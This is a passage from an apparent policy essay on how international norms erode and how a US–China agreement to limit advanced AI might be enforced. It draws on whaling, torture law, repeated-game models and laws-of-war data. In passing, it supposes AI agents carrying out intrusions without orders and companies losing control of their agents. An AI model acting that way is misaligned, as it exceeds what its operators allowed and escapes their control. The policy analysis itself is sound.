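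A government's threshold depends on what it expects to gain. With the original illustrative payoffs and no penalty, every government has a threshold of 0. A government that valued breakout at only 2.0 would hold back as long as it thought the other side was more than about 44 per cent likely to show restraint. It would therefore hold back at first if its estimate was 60 per cent, but defect if a breach lowered that estimate to 40 per cent.

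Granovetter's model gives every member's defection equal weight and assumes that everyone sees each defection and that no defector returns to compliance. In an AI agreement, a breach by the United States or China might be enough to make the other defect, while a breach by a small state might change nothing. No one can observe a government's threshold before the government acts on it.

### Disputes over application and over validity

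In the cascade, every breach counts the same, whatever reasons the offender gives. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that the reasons matter a great deal. In a *contestation of application*, governments accept a norm but dispute whether or how it covers a given case. In a *contestation of validity*, they dispute whether it should bind anyone. Under a cap on AI training, a government would contest the cap's application if it claimed that adapting an old model does not count as a training run. It would contest the cap's validity if it claimed that no country should accept such a cap.

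Disputes over how to apply a rule are normal, since no drafter can foresee every case, and these disputes often make the rule clearer. In 2005 United Nations members endorsed a "responsibility to protect", under which other states should act if a government fails to protect its people from atrocities such as genocide. Three years later a cyclone struck Myanmar, the ruling generals refused foreign aid, and France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the norm. Other governments rejected the idea, which made it clear that the norm did not cover natural disasters unless the government was responsible for massive harm to its people.

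When members dispute whether a norm is valid, they lose the grounds for calling an act a breach. If they no longer agree that they owe one another restraint, they have less reason to condemn a member who abandons it, and more members will abandon it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add that constant violation can destroy even an undisputed norm, and that arguments over how to apply a norm also damage it if they never end.

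Their main example of a dispute that changed from one kind into the other is the ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, founded in the 1940s to manage the hunt, set quotas so high that whale numbers collapsed. In the 1970s environmental campaigners won over the United States, then Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They also encouraged developing countries that did not hunt whales to join the commission, which helped them reach the three-quarters majority needed to change its rules. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium, with exceptions for scientific research and for indigenous communities that live partly on whales. The United States threatened to restrict seafood imports and fishing rights for countries that kept hunting, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped.

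The early disputes over the whaling ban were about its exceptions. The Makah, a Native American people who had not hunted whales for 70 years, asked for a quota. Japan kept whaling under a scientific permit and worked hard to argue that this was legal. Neither rejected the ban in these disputes.

During the 1990s, the whaling ban itself came into dispute. Its supporters had presented it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales remained. Scientists later concluded that some populations, including minke whales, were not endangered, but the anti-whaling states blocked or delayed proposals to relax the ban. Threats of sanctions outraged Japan, Norway and Iceland, where whaling had little economic importance but became a matter of principle. Several Caribbean and African governments joined them, objecting that former colonial powers were deciding what the rest of the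 world could eat. Japan copied its opponents by bringing sympathetic countries into the commission. In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed a declaration against the ban but lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

Members of the International Whaling Commission had become less willing to condemn violations of the ban on commercial whaling. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this partly on the campaigners' refusal to compromise and partly on the lack of a body that could settle disputes about the rules. Yet when they wrote, whaling itself had changed much less than opinion, and no cascade of violations had followed. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, but together they killed only 516 minke whales in 2012.

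Later events only partly fit the theory. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research, which settled one of the longest arguments over how the norm applied. Japan cancelled the programme and then started another. In 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to reopen commercial whaling. Japan then left the commission, and in 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. The commission lost its most prominent challenger, as one would expect after a long dispute over the norm's validity, but no wave of new whaling countries followed. Falling demand for whale meat may explain this better than respect for the norm does. Demand for advanced AI is rising, so a limit on AI would not have that protection.

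### The six-case study of 2023

Lisbeth Zimmermann, Nicole Deitelhoff, Max Lesch, Antonio Arcudi and Anton Peez tested the distinction in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). Their four contemporary cases were the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium, and the duty to prosecute atrocities through the International Criminal Court (ICC). They also studied two historical cases, the transatlantic slave trade and privateering (the licensing of private ships by governments to attack enemy trade).

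The team sorted statements from international bodies, newspapers and diplomatic records by whether the speaker challenged a norm's application or its validity. In the ICC case, for example, they counted complaints about double standards as challenges to application and claims that sitting presidents should be exempt as challenges to validity. They judged how robust a norm remained by looking at compliance and at how other members reacted to violations, and they treated a violation that drew no criticism as a sign of weakness.

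They found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed how to apply them, provided that the dispute did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, disputes shifted to core claims when states thought that international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, this shift depended on the challengers' relative power.

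Lesch and colleagues show how perceived unfairness weakened African support for the ICC. In 2008 the court's prosecutor sought an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case, as the court's statute allows, arguing that it endangered peace talks. The council only took note of the request. It also rejected a similar request about Kenya, and a proposal to let the UN General Assembly suspend cases failed to win a majority. African governments had first asked for changes within the rules, but some now described the court as a colonial instrument that hunted Africans. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to cooperate with the warrant, and al-Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment. Burundi left the court in 2017. South Africa and the Gambia also gave notice that they would leave, but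 later withdrew it.

By contrast, the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread. Lesch and colleagues think this was partly because the UN Committee against Torture used a less hierarchical procedure, in which it heard the American delegation, questioned it and published its findings. They acknowledge that the argument needs more testing. The cases also differ in that al-Bashir's prosecution worried many African leaders who could imagine being prosecuted next, while few governments had a stake in defending American interrogators.

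The finding that disputes over validity weaken norms is also partly circular. If scholars judge a norm's strength partly by what governments say about it, a government that rejects the norm lowers its measured strength just by saying so. The finding is more informative when conduct changes too, as it did when African states let al-Bashir visit. The whaling case is also a weak test, because Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had already used it to illustrate their theory in 2013.

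### Whether norms die at all

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) dispute many claims that norms have died. They re-examined four norms said to have done so: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should declare war before fighting. They argue that these norms became obsolete, changed, or were replaced by others rather than vanishing. Compliance rises and falls, so a low point is poor evidence that a norm has died, and one that seems to be fading can reappear decades later. They attribute this resilience to the larger structures each norm belongs to.

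Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, compared the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to the wider regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, with the norm against assassinating foreign enemies, which has no such regime. Their results suggest that a cluster of related norms can last even when governments challenge one of them.

The submarine rule has survived in roughly the way Percy and Sandholtz describe. The Nuremberg judges accepted that Germany could attack armed British merchant ships, but not that it could sink neutral ships in a zone it had proclaimed. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations still contains the rule, with exceptions for ships that are armed or sail in convoy. But the rule's survival did not protect merchant crews in 1942. Percy and Sandholtz consider a norm dead only when it ceases "to exist in any form",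 so a norm can survive by their definition even if nobody obeys it. An agreement on dangerous AI would fail in its purpose long before it died in that sense.

Violations may even improve a rule if an institution judges them. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch, 2023) traces this through half a century of disputes over torture. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, four European governments accused the new regime of torture. European human rights law banned torture without defining it, so the European Commission of Human Rights had to write a definition before it could rule against Greece in 1969. Its definition emphasised the purpose of the treatment, such as obtaining a confession.

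Ireland then brought a case over five British interrogation techniques: hooding, forced standing against a wall, noise, and deprivation of sleep and food. The European Commission of Human Rights found in 1976 that they amounted to torture. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights called them inhuman treatment but not torture, a word it reserved for more extreme cruelty. Britain and the United States wanted the UN Convention against Torture of 1984 to follow the court, but the convention's drafters preferred the commission's broader view.

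The court's judgment still left a loophole. An Israeli report in 1987 and an American government memorandum in 2002 both cited it to defend harsh interrogation. The UN Committee against Torture, a panel of ten experts whose findings are not binding, rejected the argument in both cases. In 2008 it published a general comment confirming that the ban applied in all circumstances, even under the threat of terrorism. By then Israel's High Court had ruled against "moderate physical pressure", and in 2014 an American delegation conceded that its country's "enhanced" techniques had been torture.

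Lesch makes a good case that these rulings clarified the law. They did less to improve compliance. Greece left the Council of Europe, the body behind the human rights treaty, before the other members could expel it, and Britain used the five techniques again in the early 2000s. Thirty years also passed between the court's judgment and the committee's general comment, whereas the parties to an AI agreement might have only months to respond.

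### What evidence would separate these accounts

Scholars disagree about whether a norm has weakened partly because they measure different things. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists legal status, compliance, implementation and agreement in public statements among the common measures. These measures can conflict. No government defends slavery, yet the International Labour Organization estimated in 2017 that 40 million people lived in modern forms of it. *Crisis in the laws of war?* objects to relying on compliance alone because compliance figures do not show why anyone obeyed or broke a rule.

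The most useful cases would be those in which conduct and argument come apart. The table gives the result that each account implies.

| What weakens norms | States secretly break a norm, deny it and go unpunished | States openly reject a norm but mostly keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unpunished breaches** | Others soon follow | The norm holds |
| **Disputes over validity** | The norm holds for some time | Condemnation fades, and compliance falls later |
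| **Neither, as norms adapt** | The norm survives in some form | The norm survives in some form |

The mercenary contracts belong in the middle column. If governments that once refused to hire private fighters began to do so after seeing others go unpunished, that would support Panke and Petersohn. Whaling belongs in the right-hand column, and so far it supports Deitelhoff and Zimmermann more on condemnation than on compliance. The prediction in the bottom row is the same in both columns, so researchers can test it only if they say in advance how much a norm may change before they count it as dead. To test Lesch's argument, researchers would need to compare violations that an institution judged with similar ones that no institution judged and see which recurred less often.

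### What follows for a young AI norm

The predictions below are inferences from these scholars' work, which was not about AI. They concern a norm with few members, vague terms and powerful challengers. The closest real example is the unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026.

On Finnemore and Sikkink's model, such a norm has barely begun. To reach the model's threshold of a third of states, about 64 of the UN's 193 members would have to adopt it, including the United States and China, since a norm on advanced AI could not work without them. If either country broke the understanding now, it would probably prevent the norm from forming. McKeown's account implies that an open American argument against restraint would do more harm than a secret violation. Company executives already make similar arguments when they revise their pledges because rivals have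 not matched them.

Panke and Petersohn's 2012 account would focus attention on the first breach that others notice and ignore. Governments could easily ignore a breach by China or the United States, because accusing either would mean imposing expensive sanctions or being seen to back down. Their later work is harder to apply, because an AI norm would combine vague terms with rapidly changing surroundings, and neither of their two patterns covers that combination. A powerful state could reinterpret the vague terms instead of abolishing the norm, and each technical advance would give it another opportunity. The norm might therefore shrink repeatedly until it restrained very little. A precise limit, such as MIRI's proposed cap on training runs, would be easier to check but more likely to be abolished outright once better algorithms had made the number obsolete. Drafters could reduce this danger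 by authorizing some body to update the figure.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction suggests that early arguments about what an AI norm covers should not cause alarm. The United States and China could disagree about whether the November understanding lets a system pick its own targets and still agree that humans should stay in control. But they have no body to settle the question, and an argument that never ended could weaken the norm. The whaling dispute also points to a danger in calling a halt temporary. If governments limited AI until scientists could show that it was safe, some would eventually claim that scientists had shown it. If the others refused to relax the limit, the dispute would shift to whether the limit was ever justified.

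The six-case study gives unfair procedures and the challengers' power as possible reasons for such a shift. Power was decisive in the historical cases, when few international institutions existed. AI has few such institutions today, so power may matter more than procedures, at least at first. Fair procedures would become more important if a treaty gave an inspectorate or council real authority over its members.

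Percy and Sandholtz's argument gives some hope that the general idea of restraint would outlast a failed treaty and return in another form. That would help little if one country had already achieved an irreversible breakout. Lesch's work suggests creating, from the start, a body that could rule on alleged breaches, with much shorter deadlines than those in the torture cases.

The accounts differ most on how to respond to a first breach by a powerful member. If impunity erodes norms, the other members should punish the offender promptly, before anyone concludes that breaches go unpunished. But American sanctions against whaling countries helped stop the hunt in the 1980s and then helped turn those countries against the ban. An offender that considered its punishment unfair might likewise go from disputing one training run to rejecting the whole limit.

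## When the threat of retaliation holds an agreement together

In the payoff table, two governments choose once, and both advance. If they expect to face the same choice every year, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. A government considering cheating must then weigh this year's gain against what it would lose in every later year, so restraint can become the better choice for both without a court or police force to impose it.

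### Restraint as an equilibrium

Game theorists call a pair of plans an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both governments to advance. A game that repeats without a known end has other equilibria. Suppose each government plans to hold back until either one advances, and then to advance in every period after that.

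The four payoffs, still only illustrative, now represent what a government gets in each period: 3.2 for breakout (T), 2.5 for joint restraint (C), 1.0 for an open race (R) and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances (S). The calculation also requires a *discount factor*, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a government values the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff one period later is worth 0.81.

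A government that always holds back gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

The numerator is what a government gains by cheating for one period, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops when the race begins. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 25 and cheating is worth 12.2.

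The threat in this plan is believable because a government whose rival breaks the agreement does better by joining the race than by holding back alone. For the same reason, a permanent race is also an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, however much they value the future, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Repetition also no longer deters cheating if everyone knows when the game will end. No one can punish cheating in the last year, so both sides cheat then. Since both will cheat in the last year anyway, neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments may not look that far ahead, but an agreement to pause AI development for exactly ten years would give them a reason to prepare for its end.

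The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that repeated contact led enemies to show restraint in the trenches of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks in quiet sectors often left each other's supply parties alone. Either side could have shelled the other's rations, but it would soon have lost its own. Generals eventually broke up many of these truces by ordering raids.

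In the trenches, each side noticed a breach at once. A government that can cheat unseen for *k* periods collects T in each of them before the race begins, so the condition for keeping the agreement becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.32. If cheating stays hidden for four periods, the discount factor must be at least 0.75. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore keep an agreement if others could detect a breach within a year, but break it if it could hide the breach for four years.

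### Breaches that end the game

In the calculation so far, the victim can still join the race when it discovers the breach. Suppose instead that a breach has a chance *q* of being decisive, in which case the cheat keeps receiving T forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, a decisive breach is worth 32, a failed one 12.2 and continued restraint 25. Cheating is the better choice when 32*q* + 12.2(1 − *q*) is more than 25, which means *q* must be above about 0.65.

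The full condition for restraint is δ^*k*(1 − *q*) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). The table applies it to the illustrative payoffs.

| Periods before others respond | Lowest discount factor that supports restraint if no breach is decisive | Highest chance of a decisive breach that restraint survives, at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

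The main doubt about applying the theory to AI is that a successful breakout, unlike shelling a ration party or raising a tariff, takes away the victim's power to retaliate. Greater patience helps little, since even a government that valued next year as much as this one would cheat if *q* were above 0.68. A harsher punishment would deter cheating only through the chance that the breach fails, because only then could the victim impose it.

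The figure of 0.65 also depends on permanent dominance being worth no more per period than one year's successful cheating. If it were worth 5 per period, the threat would fail once *q* passed about 0.36. MIRI warns that such a victory would probably kill the winner too, in which case dominance would be worth less and the threat would hold at higher values of *q*.

Nobody has measured *q* for AI. It should be low when rivals are close behind the leader and high when a cheat can work in secret on a large stock of chips. Plan A's open research would lower *q*, but both Plan A and MIRI's draft would raise it by keeping the chips in use. If *q* is high, governments would have to deter a breach by threatening to stop the cheat's project before it succeeds, because punishment afterwards would come too late.

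### Conditions for a credible threat

A government considering cheating will take a threat of retaliation seriously only if it believes that others will detect the breach, correctly identify who committed it, and be able and willing to retaliate despite the harm to themselves. It must also believe that they will not retaliate if it complies.

A state can detect a suspicious event without being able to attribute it to a treaty violation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States soon suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Without proof, Washington could not build a case for joint punishment. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

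The victim must also be able to retaliate. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) gives two examples of countries that could not. Italy had no real chance to retaliate for Allied submarine attacks on its merchant ships in the Second World War, and North Korea could not retaliate for the extensive bombing of its cities in the Korean War.

Powerful states may be able to retaliate but hesitate to do so. President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line" in 2012. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, he prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, but Congress never voted. The threat still led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal that Russia helped arrange. But Syria's government had learned that Washington was reluctant to attack, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

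A threat of retaliation has no force without assurance that a government will be spared if it complies. People often overlook this. Deterrence depends on the difference between how a government is treated if it cheats and how it is treated if it complies. Suppose that, in the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, a government believes its rival will start racing next year whatever the government does. Complying for one more year is then worth 11.5 and cheating now is worth 12.2, so the government cheats. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited this ever since as a reason not to disarm. Similarly, if Washington planned to keep tightening its limits on chip exports whether or not China kept an AI agreement, the threat to tighten them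 would give Beijing no reason to comply.

### Who punishes when there are many members

A government that imposes sanctions for a breach loses trade and may suffer sanctions in return, while members that did nothing also get a safer agreement. Each member would therefore prefer to let another act. The governments that ignored the mercenary contracts of the 2010s behaved this way.

The problem is worse when enforcement depends on the violator itself. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) models this case using NATO and the American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark. A member that helps to enforce the norm against coercing an ally benefits from upholding it and bears a share of the burden, which shrinks as more members join. A member that stays out keeps its good relations with the offender, but its reputation suffers more as more members join. The model has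 two stable outcomes, in which either the members enforce the norm together or nobody does. The result depends on how many others each member expects to act.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the offender's identity matters. One of ten members breaks a norm. Each of the others gets 1 for keeping quiet or 3 for helping to uphold the norm, but those who confront the offender split a loss of 7 equally. If three members act, each gets 3 − 7/3, or about 0.7, which is less than it would get by keeping quiet. If four act, each gets 1.25. A member will therefore act only if it expects at least three others to join it.

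Now suppose the offender is the member that protects all the others, so confronting it costs 15. Eight of the nine remaining members would have to act for taking part to be worthwhile. If the offender's protection also raised the value of keeping quiet from 1 to 2, taking part would not be worthwhile even if all nine acted.

Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's defence spending as an attempt to make joint enforcement easier. Denmark committed 42 billion kroner (about $6 billion) to the Arctic and North Atlantic in 2025, which showed its allies that one member was already paying. This is only an interpretation, and the payoffs in their model are assumptions. They tested the model by having language models play the governments, which is weak evidence of what NATO's members would do. The model may also understate the difficulty of joint enforcement because it assumes that only the enforcers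 benefit from the norm, while in a real alliance those who stayed out would usually benefit as well.

The United States and China would each be the other's main enforcer in an AI agreement like the one MIRI proposes. Neither could rely on others to punish a breach, so the two-sided game fits them better than it fits NATO. Smaller members would be in NATO's position. If the United States broke the agreement, countries that relied on it for chips or military protection would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and China would have to do most of the punishing. If the two powers tolerated each other's breaches, the other members could do little to enforce the agreement.

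### Evidence from twentieth-century wars

The laws of war are a hard test for the idea that agreements can enforce themselves, because countries that are already fighting have no higher authority to appeal to. The political scientist James Morrow studied when countries obeyed these laws, using a dataset described in Morrow and Jo (2006) that covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and Jo divided each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other, and judged how each side treated the other on up to nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, poison gas and conduct at sea.

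They scored how serious and frequent the violations were, what part the central authorities played, and how clearly the acts broke a treaty. They also scored the quality of their own evidence, since armies hide their own atrocities and invent ones by their enemies. Morrow combined seriousness and frequency into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with direct evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent frequent major violations.

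Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than half of the paired cases both sides were at the same level of compliance, and in over 90 per cent they were no more than one level apart. Once one side first violated the rules on an issue, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of responding with a violation of its own within five days. Violations on one issue did not regularly lead to violations on another, so an army might mistreat prisoners because the enemy had done so and still not use gas.

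Ratifying a treaty appears to make almost no difference in a simple comparison, but it matters more once Morrow accounts for the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct followed the other's 28 to 162 per cent more closely, depending on the comparison. Full compliance was also more likely, though Morrow considers this deterrent effect noticeable rather than strong. On issues that commanders control, such as gas and war at sea, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified and in 37 per cent when neither had. Pairs in which only one side had ratified had the worst records overall.

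*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), an earlier article by Morrow, reports that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification alone did not change how other governments behaved. This lends some support to Dodge and Hochberg's expectation that a treaty would bind the United States more than China. But in the 2009 study, joint ratification strengthened reciprocity about equally for democracies and other states. On that evidence, China's signature alone would reveal little, and its response to American conduct under a treaty both had ratified would matter more.

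Compliance varied most by issue, and was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow explains this order by how much harm individuals can do without permission. Soldiers cannot fire gas shells unless their commanders issue them, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. The other side then struggles to tell whether the shooting was one soldier's crime or a policy, and retaliating for one soldier's act can start a feud. A banned training run resembles the use of gas, because it requires a lot of equipment and a decision by senior people. An intrusion that AI agents carry out without orders is more like a soldier's crime. The threat of retaliation should therefore protect a cap on training better than it protects a ban on autonomous attacks.

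Morrow's scores summarise a whole war, so they do not show which side was responding to the other. When both sides complied, Morrow says the data cannot show whether each deterred the other or neither wanted to break the rule. A quick second violation may have been planned in advance rather than prompted by the first. The 2009 draft is also inconsistent about the effect of clear rules. It first reports that legal clarity made no difference to reciprocity when both sides had ratified, but later concludes that states responded more strongly to clear violations.

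In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, Chilton picks out the treatment of prisoners in the Second World War as the book's clearest illustration. About 4 per cent of the Western soldiers whom Germany captured died in its camps, compared with 57 per cent of the Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But ratification is only part of the explanation, and Germany was not simply responding to Soviet conduct. Before the invasion began, German commanders already had orders to shoot captured Soviet political officers, and Nazi leaders regarded Soviet prisoners as racially inferior.

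Chilton also doubts that the findings will hold in future. Nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer shows which governments intend to comply, and most wars are now fought within countries. He concludes that if signatures on any new treaty are useful because they show governments' intentions, pressing reluctant governments to sign makes every signature less informative.

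For AI, a more serious difference is that few violations in these wars were decisive. Germany's gas attack at Ypres in 1915 opened a gap in the Allied line, but the war went on for another three and a half years, and the Allies were using gas themselves within months. The data therefore show how retaliation works when *q* is low, but not what governments would do if one breach might end the contest.

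### Punishment or management

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars of international law, thought this focus on punishment was misplaced. They argued that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they helped write them and because deciding everything afresh takes a lot of work. When governments fail to comply, the cause is often a vague text, a lack of money or administrative control, or the time a country needs to adapt. The two scholars did not think sanctions would solve any of these problems, and instead recommended clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and patient discussion of disputes. Scholars call this the management approach.

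Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On compliance* that no empirical method could establish how well states comply with treaties in general. They regarded both the view that states mostly comply and the view that states cheat whenever it benefits them as starting assumptions, not facts.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed with the management school that compliance was generally good and that most treaties achieved it with little enforcement, but argued that the school had drawn the wrong lesson from this. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they often write ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties does not show that governments would keep a demanding one without enforcement. If governments capped AI training runs at ten times the size of the largest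 planned run, every country could comply without changing its plans.

The repeated game illustrates the same point. In a shallow agreement, cheating gains almost nothing. If T were 2.6 instead of 3.2, a discount factor of only 0.06 would be enough to support restraint. If a more demanding agreement raised T to 4.0, with the other payoffs unchanged, the minimum would be 0.5. On this view, deeper agreements depend more on the threat of punishment, even if their texts never mention one. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that Downs and colleagues found this dependence in some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaties had no formal enforcement provisions, but each side expected a dramatic breach to bring punishment, and that expectation helped keep the treaties in force.

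Supporters of both management and enforcement could cite the dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the radar in 1983, in a location the ABM Treaty did not allow. Moscow insisted it was for tracking objects in space. The two governments argued about it for six years, partly in a commission the treaty had created for such questions, and neither left the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. Supporters of management would credit the years of talks, while supporters of enforcement would point out that Washington had refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone.

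Morrow's study also suggests that the two approaches are less opposed than they sound. Chayes and Chayes would offer training and assistance to an army that cannot control its soldiers. But Morrow found that violations by individuals drew responses at least as strong as violations ordered by governments, and suggests that such retaliation might persuade a government to discipline its troops. Similarly, a government whose AI companies kept losing control of their agents might start to police the companies once other countries retaliated for the failures. Retaliation would help less if the government lacked the engineers or legal powers to do so.

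For a cap on frontier training, the enforcement school has the stronger case, because the possible gain from cheating is large and the United States and China have enough administrative capacity to comply. Management would matter more for the cap's definitions, which engineers will keep making obsolete, and for smaller countries that could not inspect a data centre without help. But Downs and colleagues rely on the threat of punishment, which fails if a breach is likely to be decisive, and better management would not restore that threat.

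## How retaliation turns into escalation

A threat of retaliation works best when nobody has to carry it out. Once a government carries it out, the dispute may end there or escalate until the agreement collapses. It can escalate because the first retaliation was a mistake, the two sides disagree about what response is proportionate, the offender retaliates for its punishment, or one side expects the other to cheat and breaks the agreement first.

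### Retaliation by mistake

On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats. The attack almost certainly never happened, but a real one two days earlier made the report easy to believe. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese bases the next day, and within the week Congress authorised the president to use force in the region.

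A simple model shows how much damage such errors can do. A government following a plan called tit-for-tat holds back at first, then copies what its rival did in the previous period. Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980, but it works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two governments, A and B, both follow it, and each has a small chance in any period of doing the opposite of what the plan requires. For example, a company might lose control of its agents, or an analyst might misread what a rival's data centre is doing. The table shows what happens after two such errors, using the same illustrative payoffs as before.

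| Period | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrain | Restrain | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Advance (error) | Restrain | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Restrain | Advance | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | Advance | Restrain | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Advance (error) | Advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Advance | Advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After the first error, A and B take turns punishing each other, and only another error can stop them. A's second error, in period 5, starts a race. If B had made the error in that period instead, both would have returned to restraint. The race lasts until one side holds back by mistake, and then they go back to taking turns punishing each other.

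Since both sides are equally likely to err, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes in the long run. The average payoff is therefore (2.5 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4, or 1.825, compared with 2.5 if neither side ever made a mistake.

Making errors rarer would make each phase last longer but would not raise that average, because even rare errors eventually lead play to the same mix of outcomes from any starting point (*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, 2016). If each side errs in one period out of 100, the first error comes after about 50 periods on average, or about four years for two governments that review each other's conduct every month.

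The plan used earlier to support restraint, which was to race forever after any breach, does even worse because the first error ends restraint for good. A plan that sometimes forgave a breach would do better. Governments can also talk to each other, which the model leaves out, and they don't always respond in kind to what looks like an attack. Pakistan didn't retaliate when the stray Indian missile landed there in 2022.

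### Disputes over proportion, and punishing the punisher

Governments need a common measure of harm to respond proportionately, and they often have none. Suppose each side tries to match the harm it suffers but judges that harm to be 20% greater than the other side does. Each response is then 20% larger than the act before it, and the tenth is about six times as large as the original breach, although neither government meant to escalate. A banned training run would be especially hard to match. The other side could answer with its own training run, a tariff or a cyberattack, and the two governments would probably disagree about which was equal to the offence.

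Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, studied punishment and revenge in a laboratory experiment with 84 students at the University of London. They played ten rounds in groups of four, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Each token given to a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, so the group gained when players gave, but each player earned more by keeping the tokens. In one version, nobody could punish. In another, players saw what the others had given and could pay to destroy part of another player's earnings, and the punished player could then pay to retaliate against the punisher.

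When the groups changed every round, players retaliated after a quarter of the 136 punishments. About 55 per cent of these retaliations were equal to the original punishment and 13 per cent were larger, so escalation was uncommon. But the game measured punishment in exact points, and governments have no comparable unit.

The prospect of counter-punishment did more harm, because it made players less willing to punish those who gave little. By the last round, players gave an average of 3.1 tokens, compared with about 9 in a control session where nobody could punish back. The working paper's overall average is less reliable, because the paper reports that allowing both punishment and counter-punishment raised giving by only 5 per cent, while its figures for the three sessions imply a rise of about 40 per cent. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis,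 2008), reports that cooperation broke down and that groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

People also punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players could punish once in each round and never learned who had punished them. In every city, some players still spent money to harm people who had given at least as much as they had. This was most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, and least common in Nottingham, Melbourne and Boston.

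Revenge partly explains why players punished people who had given as much as they had or more. The more punishment players received in one round, the more they spent on this kind of punishment in the next. The effect was strong in seven of the 16 cities. Punishment was anonymous, so players who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them. Generous players were the obvious suspects because they were the most likely to have punished others for giving little. A government that suffered an anonymous cyberattack after breaking an AI agreement might similarly blame the agreement's strongest supporters.

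When Herrmann and colleagues let students punish each other, the most cooperative group gave 90 per cent of their tokens and the least cooperative gave 29 per cent. In cities where students punished cooperators more, they cooperated less, and punishing someone for giving little did less to raise that person's contributions. Punishment of cooperators was also more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. This is discouraging for relations between great powers, because no court can compel them to obey. But the comparison covers only 16 groups of students, who played for small sums and answered to nobody, whereas a government has to justify its retaliation to allies, officials and often voters.

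### Breaking the agreement first

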